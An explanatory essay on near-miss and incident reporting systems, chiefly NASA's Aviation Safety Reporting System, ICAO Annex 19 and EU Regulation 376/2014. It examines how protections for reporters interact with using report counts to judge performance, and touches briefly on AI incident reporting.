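# Near-miss reports: using them to learn and using them to judge performance

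## Near misses, reports and the two uses made of them

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Airlines, railways, hospitals, chemical plants and nuclear power stations collect reports of near misses from their workers to find weak points before an accident happens. Many of these reports are voluntary, and the people who file them often have to describe their own mistakes. Governments have also begun to ask for incident reports about artificial intelligence (AI). A collection of such reports helps prevent accidents, but it also looks like a record of who has had the most trouble, which tempts regulators and employers to use it to judge performance.

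### Terms

Suppose a tenant goes to bed with a gas ring still lit under a pan, and the smell wakes her flatmate, who turns the ring off before anything burns. That is a near miss. The knob on the cooker had been loose for months, and the smoke alarm had a flat battery. Both are precursors, which are events or conditions that commonly come before a serious accident. Near misses are also precursors. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), which came out of a workshop of specialists from aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and health care, uses a similarly broad definition. It notes that some bodies, including the US nuclear regulator, reserve "precursor" for events above a set level of severity. An appendix, *A Note on Definitions* (2004), describes a near miss as an almost complete accident, in which one more event would have caused the harm.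 By that definition, the flat battery alone is a precursor but not a near miss.

A report is mandatory if a law or licence requires it, usually above some threshold of severity, and voluntary if no rule does. A tenant's lease, for example, may require her to tell the landlord about a fire, but not about a pan that nearly started one. Most industries divide reporting in roughly this way. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked at nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that mandates generally cover severe harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend the same division for AI.

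Mandatory and voluntary reporting are not fully distinct. Barach and Small (2000), in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, reviewed 25 reporting systems outside medicine and concluded that all reporting is to some extent voluntary, since the person who saw the event still has to decide to write it down. In *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, the inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services examined 94 harm events that hospitals had recorded internally. Federal or state requirements obliged the hospitals to report 15 of these events to an outside body, but they reported five.

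### Why study events in which nothing happened

The simplest reason to learn from near misses is that there are so many of them. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) estimates that near misses in health care are 7 to 100 times as common as events that harm a patient, and Barach and Small give a range of 3 to 300. These ranges are too wide to support a fixed ratio between near misses and accidents, but they do mean that a single hospital ward, which may go years without a death from error, can gather enough near misses in a few months to see which problems recur.

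Near misses also show which safeguards held, whereas accident investigations mostly find the ones that failed. The Institute of Medicine divides an incident into an initial failure, a dangerous situation, the failure of the official defences, and a recovery, in which somebody notices the danger and corrects it in time. In the kitchen example, someone forgot to turn off the ring, the pan heated up, the alarm stayed silent, and the flatmate stepped in. The recovery depended on the flatmate's sense of smell, which is not a reliable safeguard.

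Evidence is also easier to gather after a near miss than after an accident. The equipment is usually intact, and people are more willing to talk because they have less reason to fear a lawsuit. The National Academy of Engineering describes a near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, where operators misread the signals from a stuck relief valve but recovered in time. The plant's managers documented the event and learned from it, but told nobody outside the plant. A year and a half later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the signals confused the operators there too, and part of the core melted.

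Near misses need careful interpretation for two reasons. First, they are ambiguous, because something went wrong but the system coped. NASA had seen foam from the fuel tank strike the space shuttle on 65 of the 79 missions for which it had photographs, and its managers came to treat the strikes as normal until one led to the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. Second, near misses and accidents may not have the same causes. The Institute of Medicine concedes that a shared set of causes has not been firmly established in health care, although research on railways found broadly similar patterns of failure in both. The institute also cites a study of medication errors in which massive overdoses tended to remain near misses because staff noticed them, while modest overdoses more often reached the patient. A hospital can learn from both sorts of error, but a count that treats them as equal will give a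 poor estimate of the danger to patients.

### Learning and judging

People can read a near-miss report to learn what happened and how to prevent it, or to judge who did badly. The landlord who hears about the pan and wants to learn from it tightens the knob and replaces the battery, and he hardly needs to know which tenant it was.

Judging takes three forms:

- **Punishing a person.** The landlord evicts the tenant.
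- **Sanctioning an organisation.** The city fines the landlord for the dead alarm.
- **Scoring someone on the count.** The city ranks landlords by the number of kitchen near misses that their tenants have reported, and gives those with the most reports fewer building permits.

A precursor count is the number of precursors recorded in a period, used as a measure of performance.

Learning and judging performance require different designs for a reporting system. Wei and Heim, who call the second aim accountability, found that systems built for both are rare, since a voluntary channel that leads straight to a regulator will attract few reports if a fine may follow. The Institute of Medicine's committee went further than most and wanted the output of a near-miss system never to lead to blame or punishment for individual employees, "or even be used to evaluate them". That rule covers staff but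 does not settle whether a health ministry may use that output to evaluate the hospital.

Most of the familiar protections deal with punishment. A waiver of sanction is a promise not to penalise someone who reported, even if an investigator finds a violation. De-identification removes details that would show who reported or which organisation was involved. Just culture is a principle that employers and courts can use to decide when to be lenient. It exempts honest errors from punishment, but not gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

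These protections do not necessarily protect anyone against a score. An authority can promise not to penalize someone for an event, but the report still adds to the total on which the score is based. Even if landlords promise never to evict a tenant over a near miss, the city promises never to fine a landlord who passes one on, and both keep their word, a city that ranks landlords by their number of reports will still place one with ninety below one with ten. The landlord with ninety then has a reason to stop asking his tenants about their cookers, and the tenants, who have nothing to fear, may never notice. De-identification would help him only if it removed his own name as well as the tenant's, and then the city could not rank him.

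People who work in safety also have reasons to count near misses. The National Academy of Engineering says one benefit of precursor data is that they show whether a system is getting safer or more dangerous when accidents are too rare to show this. An organisation can reasonably use its own figures this way if it knows how its reporting has changed. An outsider comparing two organisations usually doesn't know this.

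### What a count of reports contains

Three quantities determine how many reports arrive:

reports = true events × share detected × reporting share

The share detected is the fraction of events that anyone notices, and the reporting share is the fraction of those that somebody then reports. The formula is true by definition, so it doesn't depend on any theory of why people report. It shows that a low count can result from few events, poor detection or people not reporting what they notice.

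In an invented example, organisations A and B do the same amount of work and are equally good at noticing what goes wrong.

| | Detected near misses | Reporting share | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation A | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| Organisation B | 400 | 20% | 80 |

B looks twice as safe as A but is half as safe. Because B has twice as many near misses, it would still report fewer than A at any reporting share below 40%, which is half of A's.

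Comparing an organisation's report count with its own past counts is no more reliable. Suppose B cuts its near misses from 400 to 300 and persuades its staff to report 60% of them. It now files 180 reports, more than double its old count of 80, even though its near misses fell by a quarter. A could match that old count of 80 by halving its near misses, which would take money and years. It could also do so by letting the share it reports fall from 80% to 40%, and a longer form and some criticism from managers might be enough to cause that.

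In practice, the share of events that are reported varies widely. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US aviation systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025, checked whether hospitals' own systems contained harm events that the office had already identified among Medicare patients. Half were missing, in many cases because staff did not regard the event as harm or did not usually record events of that kind. Hospitals are unlikely to do better with near misses, which leave less of a trace.

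The hospital findings also show that the formula's "true events" cannot be counted until someone defines an event. The definition can greatly change the count, as it does around Washington's Reagan National Airport, where an army helicopter and an airliner collided in January 2025, killing 67 people. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026), who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, gave Congress the board's analysis. In one voluntary programme, pilots had filed 85 reports of near misses between helicopters and airplanes around the airport from February 2020 to October 2024, or about 18 a year. Automatic tracking data from a mostly overlapping period showed the two kinds of aircraft within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month.

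The pilots' 18 reports a year do not give a true reporting share, because pilots and controllers also used other channels and the figures do not match reports to encounters one by one. The apparent share also depends on how a close encounter is defined. KBIA (2025), a public radio station, carried the board's count of 15,214 close encounters between October 2021 and December 2024. The pilots filed less than one report for every two hundred of these, but one nautical mile is a generous limit, and many of the encounters may have alarmed nobody. In 85 of them (the match with the number of pilots' reports is a coincidence), the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. That is about 26 a year, and the number of pilots' reports is more than half of that.

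Automatic detection was not enough by itself. A Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) system built to flag risky operations produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the agency's reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. According to Homendy, the reviews were subjective and focused largely on compliance with the rules and much less on risk. In effect, the reviewers used the data to judge performance when they could have used it to learn. The board has since recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition of a close encounter and publish a database of them.

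### Campbell's law

Near-miss counts already mislead because organisations differ. Rewards and penalties make this worse by giving people a reason to change the count. The psychologist Donald Campbell described the general problem in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Later writers call this Campbell's law. Campbell was claiming both that the indicator becomes less reliable and that the activity it measures gets worse.

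One of his examples is close to near-miss reporting. Some US police departments came under pressure over their clearance rates, the proportion of recorded crimes that they solved. Officers could raise the rate by failing to record a complaint, or by waiting to record it until they had solved the crime. This was hard to check because there was no independent record of complaints. Most near misses also lack an independent record, such as a radar track. If a nurse catches a wrong dose and tells nobody, there is usually no other evidence of the error.

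When a hospital lowers its near-miss count by discouraging reports, it distorts the count and also loses the reports it would have learned from. A factory that falsifies its output figures, by contrast, still makes its goods, even if badly. Hospital staff may also lose the habit of reporting, and the Institute of Medicine holds that each decision to report a near miss helps to change how staff think and behave.

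Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal and that some official statistics, such as the census and the cost-of-living index, seemed relatively immune to the pressure his law describes. Some arrangements may therefore withstand it. The cases from aviation, rail, health care and AI are meant to show what happened to reporting when an authority protected the reports, punished the people in them, counted them or rewarded them. Whether a government could grade the private AI regulators it licenses on precursor counts, without losing the voluntary reports that the counts come from, depends on the answer.

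## NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes confidential reports of hazards and mistakes from anyone who works in or uses American airspace. NASA has run it since April 1976. The FAA pays most of the cost but does not see who filed the reports, because it also fines pilots and suspends their certificates (licences). People designing reporting schemes for railways, hospitals and, more recently, AI have used the system as a model.

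### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, near Washington. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, went down to 1,800 feet too early and flew into a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, as NASA recounts in *ASRS*, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach at night, narrowly missed the mountain and discovered the error only after landing. They reported it through United's new internal programme, and United sent a notice to all its pilots. TWA's pilots never heard about it, because the airlines had no system for sharing such warnings. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, the lessons of the near miss did not reach the people who later had the accident.

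The National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the FAA set up an incident reporting system, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). The FAA launched one on 30 April 1975.

### Why the FAA handed the reports to NASA

Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), if anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the FAA would not discipline anyone involved, unless the case included an accident, a crime, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But the report went to the FAA's own headquarters, and a reporter who wanted anonymity had to tick a box requesting it "to the extent permitted by law".

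The FAA's 1975 reporting programme, which preceded NASA's, drew few reports. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law journal history, attributes this largely to distrust. Pilots' and controllers' organisations had helped the FAA with an earlier study of near midair collisions and believed that the agency had manipulated or left out what they told it. The FAA had also broken a promise of immunity in a reporting scheme for near misses between aircraft, which it ran from 1968 to 1971. It withdrew the immunity after about a year, then abandoned the scheme because so few reports came in. This account comes from congressional testimony by groups that were defending immunity at the time, so they had a reason to stress its importance. Still, the FAA itself conceded in 1975 that people's willingness to report under an earlier scheme had depended heavily on anonymity.

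NASA had no power to punish pilots, and scientists at its Ames Research Center in California were already studying human error in flying. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), NASA began receiving and analysing the reports on 15 April 1976. Eisenbraun records that the number of reports rose about tenfold. The new system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

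Eisenbraun treats the jump as apparent confirmation that immunity mattered. The two circulars suggest a different explanation, because the FAA's own programme had already waived discipline for everyone involved. The main change in 1976 was that NASA received the reports instead of the FAA. Aviation organisations also began recommending the system to their members, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of NASA's role. But those organisations had opposed the programme while the FAA ran it, despite its broad waiver.

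NASA was a useful custodian because it wanted candid accounts for its research, gained nothing from a conviction and had no airline to protect. NASA argues that an airline that collects its own reports may be tempted to suppress those that make it look bad. An advisory committee of the system's users, including pilots' and controllers' organisations, oversees NASA's handling of it. The arrangement also stops the FAA from choosing which findings are published, and in 1979 a NASA report contradicted the FAA's projections of near midair collisions.

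The separation has drawbacks. NASA can't order anyone to repair a runway light or redraw a chart. It also warns users of its *ASRS Database Online* that it does not check whether reports are true. Once NASA has removed a reporter's name, nobody can ask the reporter further questions. In 1979 the FAA complained that much of the data it received from NASA was nearly a year old and unverified, whereas the FAA could check its own data because it knew the sources.

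### One report, step by step

Suppose a first officer enters the wrong altitude, and the captain notices only after the airliner has climbed 400 feet above the level that air traffic control assigned. The first officer fills in NASA's form online or on paper. An identification strip at the top contains her name, address and telephone number.

NASA stamps each report with the date and time. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days to check for crimes and accidents. NASA refers crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA. It includes the reporter's name in both cases. Flying at the wrong altitude is neither a crime nor an accident, so NASA does not pass on the name of someone who reports it.

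If a report is unclear, an analyst can telephone the reporter, which NASA calls a callback. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed a callback, and the analysts reached about 70% of those reporters. NASA keeps each reporter's name for a short time so that analysts can make these calls, which would be impossible if the form were fully anonymous.

NASA then returns the stamped strip to her as proof that she reported, and keeps no copy. Analysts remove anything else that could identify her or others in the report. If the captain has also filed, they combine the two accounts into one record. They select some reports for full analysis, code them by type of event and put the results in a database that anyone can search online. NASA destroys the original reports.

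When a report reveals a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. Eisenbraun describes a pilot who was flying by sight towards Las Vegas on a moonless night in the 1970s. The controller cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet and gave him a heading. Uneasy about the terrain, he asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before he learned that it was 4,800 feet. His report was the second of its kind that NASA had received, and NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedures at Las Vegas. The United crew's report in 1974 had concerned a similar danger, but nobody outside United was in a position to receive it.

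### The ban and the waiver

The FAA's advisory circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (AC 00-46F, 2021) gives the current terms and describes two protections that are easy to confuse.

A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, forbids the FAA from using a report submitted to NASA, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA has also promised not to ask NASA for anything that would identify the people involved, and it states that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

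Under the ban, the FAA can still act on what it learns elsewhere. If a controller saw on radar that the first officer's airliner had climbed too high, the FAA can open a case using the radar data and the controller's account. Air Facts Journal points out that the agency usually has this kind of information.

The other protection, a waiver of sanction, then becomes important. The FAA treats the filing of a report as a sign of "a constructive attitude". It may still find that the first officer broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets all of these conditions:

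- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

She proves the last of these with the stamped strip. She doesn't have to show the FAA what she wrote.

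AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide by a lawyer at the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, warns pilots that a finding of violation stays on their record even if they use the waiver. The finding also counts against the five-year condition, so a pilot who uses the waiver this year cannot use it for another mistake next year. The ban still covers every report she files. Air traffic controllers come under a separate programme for the waiver.

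### How the FAA narrowed the waiver

The waiver was much broader under the 1976 terms, when a single report protected everyone involved in an incident, including people who didn't know about the report. The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had reported a given incident. If someone had, or if the FAA missed the deadline, it could not discipline anyone involved, except in cases of serious misconduct. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1979) sharply narrowed the waiver, and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1985) relaxed one of the new limits.

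| Year of circular | Who receives reports | Whom a report protects from penalties | Time limit | Earlier violations that rule out the waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | FAA | Everyone involved | 5 days | None |
| 1976 | NASA | Everyone involved | 5 days, or 15 with early notice | None |
| 1979 | NASA | The reporter | 10 days | Any since the programme began in 1975 |
| 1985 | NASA | The reporter | 10 days | Any in the previous 5 years |
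| 2021 | NASA | The reporter | 10 days from the violation or from learning of it | Any in the previous 5 years |

Langhorne Bond, who headed the FAA, had wanted to go further. In March 1979 he announced that he would end "blanket immunity" while keeping reporters anonymous, arguing that freedom from self-incrimination was different from "freedom from accountability." He told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 and had been unable to take another 116 because of the immunity. He also objected that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

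John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, disputed the damage. He estimated that about 28% of the halted cases had stopped because the FAA did not query NASA within the 45 days, a problem that a small administrative change could have fixed. The pilots' and controllers' organisations also protested, and some of them seem to have misread the plan as letting the FAA build cases from the reports themselves. Burton had worried about this misunderstanding, and questioned whether pilots who already distrusted the FAA would keep reporting even if it carefully explained the difference between anonymity and immunity.

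Bond compromised, and the new terms took effect on 1 July 1979. The reporter kept a waiver, but it no longer covered anyone else, and the FAA could finish its investigation and record a violation. The FAA also strengthened the ban on using reports against the pilots who filed them by writing it into its regulations.

Reporting continued after the change to the waiver, though apparently at a lower rate. The FAA's circulars give totals of over 17,000 reports by June 1979 and over 42,000 by February 1985, which works out to roughly 5,400 a year before the change and 4,400 a year after it. Both totals are rounded and may have been out of date when the FAA printed them. The true loss could be larger, because once each person needed proof of filing to get the waiver, a captain and a first officer had reason to send separate reports about the same mistake. Eisenbraun predicted that this would keep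 the volume up while changing what it meant. By 1997 the system was receiving about 32,000 reports a year.

This still turned out far better than the earlier near-miss scheme, which ended after the FAA revoked its immunity. In 1979 the FAA kept NASA in charge of the reports and left reporters some protection. A reporting system can probably continue under a narrower waiver if people still trust whoever holds the reports, though one case is weak evidence for a general rule.

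### Do pilots file only to escape penalties?

Bond's complaint about the blank forms implied that many reports were a kind of insurance. AOPA's lawyer agrees that pilots often file to get the waiver. In its notes for database users, the FAA accepts that some people report to minimise their culpability, but says this is increasingly the exception. It gives no figures.

The best numbers come from queries that the FAA sent to NASA in 1978. The system's managers examined about 3,300 of them and found a matching report for only 175. They estimated that about 3% of all reports concerned matters that the FAA was pursuing. Some of the other 97% may also have involved violations, though Eisenbraun concludes that none did. A pilot who fears a penalty will file within days, before he knows whether anyone noticed his mistake, and usually nobody will pursue him. The 3% is therefore an estimate of how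 often reporters might have needed protection from a penalty, which is probably much less often than they filed to get it.

There is better evidence that people did not report only to escape a penalty. A pilot whose mistake nobody else saw has little reason to fear one, yet a NASA official told Congress in 1979 that it was not uncommon for reporters to describe errors they would not admit to anyone else. Bond himself said that observers or third parties had reported six in ten of the incidents that involved human error. They had no penalty of their own to escape, although under the rules of the time they may have been protecting a colleague from one.

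Defenders of the system can also reply that a lesson is useful whatever the reporter's motive. AOPA gives the example of a pilot whose lightly loaded aircraft climbed too fast for its pressurisation system and exceeded an operating limit. That was potentially a violation, so he had good reason to want the waiver. Other pilots of the same aircraft could still learn that flying it nearly empty carries a risk they might not have considered. Of the 1,464 reports from the first quarter, 1,407 contained information relevant to safety.

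The waiver depends on proof that a report exists, and the FAA never reads the report itself, so a pilot gains nothing with the FAA by slanting the account in his favour or by making it thorough. NASA issues the same stamped strip as proof of filing even if the report is only a few vague lines, and then has to call the pilot for the missing details.

### What the counts cannot show

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 8,800 a month. The aviation news service AIN (2025) put the average for 2025 at 11,000 a month. The system had received more than 2.3 million reports by its fiftieth anniversary, according to its monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK* (2026).

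NASA warns against using this large collection to measure how often things go wrong, writing that voluntary reports "cannot be considered a representative sample of the underlying population of events they describe". The FAA says people should not generally use its copy of the database "to determine distributions or trends". The system's founders hoped to use it to spot trends, but by that they meant recurring problems, like the one at Las Vegas. Two reports were enough to spot that problem, and nobody had to know how many other pilots had experienced it without reporting it.

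The counts are unrepresentative partly because some people have more incentive to file than others. In February 2026, NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots and 260 from mechanics. There may be more of these pilots than mechanics, and they may know the system better and have more to gain from the waiver, so the counts do not show that they made eighteen times as many mistakes. The FAA lists awareness of the system and differences in motivation among the reasons events go unreported.

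The incentive also varies with the kind of mistake. The waiver is worth most to a pilot who thinks somebody else noticed the mistake. A controller who sees a possible violation may tell the pilot over the radio and give him a telephone number to call, and the pilot can still file with NASA after that and qualify for the waiver. If the FAA gave controllers a tool that caught twice as many altitude errors, more pilots would get the telephone number and more of them would send reports. The count of reported altitude errors would rise even if everyone flew exactly as before, because the share detected and the reporting share in the previous section's formula would both have gone up.

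The totals also change for other reasons. They fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and recovered as flying did. When they rose in 2023, NASA called the increase a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. That may well be right, but more flying or more mistakes could also raise the count. Falling counts are just as hard to interpret. When reports declined in 2025 in a programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation, the foundation suggested better safety as one explanation but cautioned that employees might be taking part less. AIN thought lower participation could be more likely, because reports to NASA remained high.

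The number of alerts NASA issues is a rough check on whether more reports mean more danger. In the system's first quarter, which began in April 1976, NASA issued 130 alert bulletins, or about 43 a month, from fewer than 500 reports a month. In February 2026 it issued 36 alerts from 8,846 reports. Monthly reports had grown about eighteenfold, while alerts had, if anything, fallen slightly. These figures give little evidence that American airspace had become more dangerous in proportion to the growth in reports, though NASA may have changed its threshold for issuing alerts over fifty years, and a single month is a small sample.

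The counts can only give a minimum number of events. If a thousand pilots truthfully report separate altitude errors in a year, at least a thousand such errors happened. This minimum is of little use for comparing airlines, since the airline with fewer reports may just have pilots who report less often. The aviation organisations prevented such comparisons by agreeing to recommend the system to their members in 1976 only after the FAA had consented to keep the names of individual airlines out of the database.

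## ICAO Annex 19 and European Union Regulation 376/2014

The FAA's promises about reports to NASA bind only American authorities. The international rules come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, whose Annex 19 covers safety management. Under Annex 19, governments may generally use voluntary safety reports only to maintain or improve safety. They must also measure the safety of their aviation systems, and reports are an obvious source of figures. The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 contains similar protections and is binding in all member states. Neither text mentions scoring an airline or a regulator on the number of reports.

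### How far an annex binds

ICAO's member states have all joined the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation, whose annexes contain the technical rules. ICAO's council can amend the annexes, and its amendments take effect unless a majority of states disapprove.

ICAO's *Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (second edition, 2016) contains Standards and Recommended Practices. States undertake to conform to Standards, which use the word "shall", and a state that cannot do so must notify ICAO of the difference. States undertake only to try to follow Recommended Practices, which use "should". An appendix has the same force as the rules it belongs to, while notes and attachments only explain or guide.

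Even a Standard binds less firmly than a national law. In the letter *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), ICAO's secretary general reminded states that Standards have "conditional binding force", because they bind a state only to the extent that it has not notified a difference. A guidance note attached to the letter sorts these differences into categories, including one for national rules that are less protective than ICAO's. The secretary general also complained that states' notifications are often late or out of date.

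Under Annex 19, states are to use their own laws, regulations and policies to protect people who file reports, and they can adapt that protection to their legal systems. A pilot whose airline punishes her over a report therefore usually needs a national law to rely on.

### What Annex 19 protects

The main rules are in section 5.3 of the annex and its Appendix 3. States must protect data from voluntary reporting systems, but protecting data from mandatory systems is only a Recommended Practice. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* explains that some states see less need to encourage reports that the law already requires. Others protect both equally, because a legal duty may not be enough to make people report, and a reporter who feels safe may add details that the law does not require.

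The protection also covers the sources of the data, which can be organisations, such as an airline that passes its pilots' reports to the aviation authority. If an official investigation of an accident or incident begins, Annex 13 separately protects the investigation's records.

Unless an exception applies, ICAO bars states from using protected data for:

- disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings against employees, operational personnel (such as pilots, controllers and mechanics) or organisations
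- disclosure to the public
- any purpose other than maintaining or improving safety

Section 5.3 still allows states to use reports for any preventive, corrective or remedial action that safety requires. ICAO's manual gives the example of an air traffic controller who briefly lost consciousness at work. No aircraft came too close to another, and the controller's own report was the only evidence that anything had happened. The authority needs to know who the controller is, and may take the person off duty for a medical examination. The manual recommends doing this without loss of pay or reputation, because others would be unlikely to report the same thing if the controller were simply dismissed. If the controller had reported to NASA under the American system, the FAA would normally not have learned the name.

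Under the manual, remedial action can include suspending or revoking the licence of someone who no longer qualifies for it. The manual acknowledges that the holder may regard this as punishment. It says there should be "a clear and demonstrable link" between the action and safety, and that states should avoid financial or reputational harm to the source where they can. States should prohibit the use of reports for action whose purpose and effect are purely punitive, unless an exception applies.

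### Who can lift the protection

A "competent authority", which each state designates, can make an exception in three situations:

1. The facts reasonably indicate that gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime may have caused the event.
2. Releasing the data is necessary for the proper administration of justice.
3. Releasing the data is necessary to maintain or improve safety.

In the second and third situations, but not the first, Appendix 3 also requires the authority to find that the benefits outweigh the likely harm to future reporting at home and abroad.

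Suppose a passenger injured in a hard landing sues the airline, and her lawyer asks the court for every voluntary report the airline holds about landings. Under ICAO's manual, the court first decides whether the reports are necessary, which they may not be if the flight recorder shows the same facts. If they are necessary, the court weighs their value to the case against the damage their release could do to future reporting. The manual suggests that the court require the lawyer to specify what information she wants, why it is relevant and why she cannot get it elsewhere. If the court releases anything, it can close the hearing or forbid publication. Removing names may not conceal the airline's identity, because the aircraft type reveals it if no other airline in the country flies that type.

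The second step is hard to carry out because, although a judge can see what a report would add to the case, nobody can tell the judge how many future reports its release will deter.

The competent authority also need not be independent of whoever wants the data. The manual suggests a court for litigation and a government department for freedom-of-information requests, but it suggests the aviation regulator itself when the regulator wants to take action for safety. Every reporting system must have a custodian, but Appendix 3 does not require the custodian to be separate from the enforcer in the way that NASA is separate from the FAA.

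### Attachment E and the "administration of justice"

The wording of these exceptions goes back to Attachment E of ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*, which governs accident investigations. ICAO's assembly recognised in 2004 that many national laws might not adequately protect safety information from inappropriate use. Attachment E offered states principles for drafting better laws, but only as guidance.

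Attachment E already allowed release where "necessary for the proper administration of justice", if the release outweighed the harm to future reporting. Critics objected that this was too vague. The attachment does not define the administration of justice or say which "appropriate authority" decides. A prosecutor can argue that justice requires evidence of a crime, and an injured passenger that it requires evidence of fault. A broad reading of the exception could cover most cases in which a reporter would want protection.

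ICAO later copied the attachment into Annex 19 as guidance, according to Imibo's summary of the annex's history, *ICAO Annex 19, Safety Management*. An ICAO task force then proposed stronger protections. The non-profit Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Endorses State Letter Arising From ICAO Task Force on Safety Information* (2014) urged states to adopt them quickly. In 2016 ICAO turned the guidance into Standards, which have applied since November 2019.

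The revision dealt with only part of the criticism. States must now specify the conditions for protection, and the manual explains how to weigh a request, but Appendix 3 still leaves the phrase about the administration of justice undefined.

Another change, which matters more for scoring, lets an airline claim protection that was previously aimed at its staff. Attachment E defined inappropriate use as proceedings against operational personnel or disclosure to the public. Appendix 3 also bars proceedings against organisations.

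### The European Union's binding version

Regulation 376/2014 has applied since November 2015. As an EU regulation, it is directly part of the law of every member state, so an employee can rely on it in a national court.

Regulation 376/2014 sets up a mandatory and a voluntary reporting channel. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain other staff must report listed types of event that may pose a significant risk to safety, generally within 72 hours. Their organisation then has another 72 hours to pass the report to the authority. Staff can use the voluntary channel for events outside the list and for anything else they consider a hazard. Unlike Annex 19, the regulation gives the same protection to both channels.

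Article 15 forbids authorities and organisations to use the information to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than maintaining or improving aviation safety. Article 16 adds protections for people:

- **From the state.** Authorities may not start proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent breach of the law that they know about only because someone reported it. National criminal law takes precedence over this rule.
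- **In disciplinary or administrative proceedings.** Nobody may use a report against the person who filed it or anyone it mentions.
- **From the employer.** An employer may not treat staff or contractors worse because of what a report reveals, whether they filed it or it mentions them.

Suppose a mechanic reports that a colleague left a spanner inside an engine and that both of them missed it in the final check. Article 16 of Regulation 376/2014 prevents their employer from using the report to discipline either of them, unless an exception applies. According to ICAO's manual, Annex 19 does not protect people who are only mentioned in a report, such as the colleague, although states may choose to protect them. Since 1979, the FAA's waiver has also covered only the reporter.

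The protections in Article 16 do not apply to wilful misconduct, or to a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. To help enforce the protections, each organisation must adopt internal rules on just culture after consulting staff representatives, and each member state must name a body that employees can complain to.

The regulation leaves criminal law to the member states, so the difficulty over the administration of justice remains. The regulation requires the states' aviation and judicial authorities to agree in advance on how to balance justice against the need for continued reporting.

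| | Annex 13, Attachment E | Annex 19, Appendix 3 | Regulation 376/2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Guidance | Standards, unless a state notifies a difference | Directly binding in EU member states |
| Reports covered | Voluntary and mandatory | Voluntary; mandatory by recommendation only | Voluntary and mandatory |
| Limits on proceedings protect | Operational personnel | Employees, operational personnel and organisations | Reporters and people they mention |
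| Treatment of criminal justice | Release allowed after weighing the harm to reporting, or without weighing if intent to cause damage, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct may have caused the event | Release allowed after weighing, or without weighing if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime may have caused the event | National criminal law still applies |

### The duty to measure safety

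The 2016 edition of Annex 19 defines a safety performance indicator as a data-based parameter for monitoring and assessing safety performance. For example, an indicator could be the number of times per 10,000 flights that an aircraft enters a runway without permission. A target is the value that an airline or a state plans to reach over a given period. Airlines and other service providers must check their performance against their indicators and targets, and ICAO recommends that states make sure those indicators and targets are acceptable.

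A new version of the annex applies from 26 November 2026. ICAO's council adopted it as Amendment 2 in June 2025, and ICAO's *Annex Amendments That Have Become Effective in 2025* (2025) confirms that states did not block it. The protections move from section 5.3 to section 5.4 and hardly change, but ICAO considerably strengthens the duty to measure:

- States must set indicators for their whole aviation system, with qualitative evidence as needed and targets where appropriate. This replaces a duty to set an "acceptable level of safety performance", which some states had found difficult.
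- States must monitor the safety performance of individual service providers. As ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), a presentation to regulators in Cairo, points out, ICAO had previously only recommended a periodic review.
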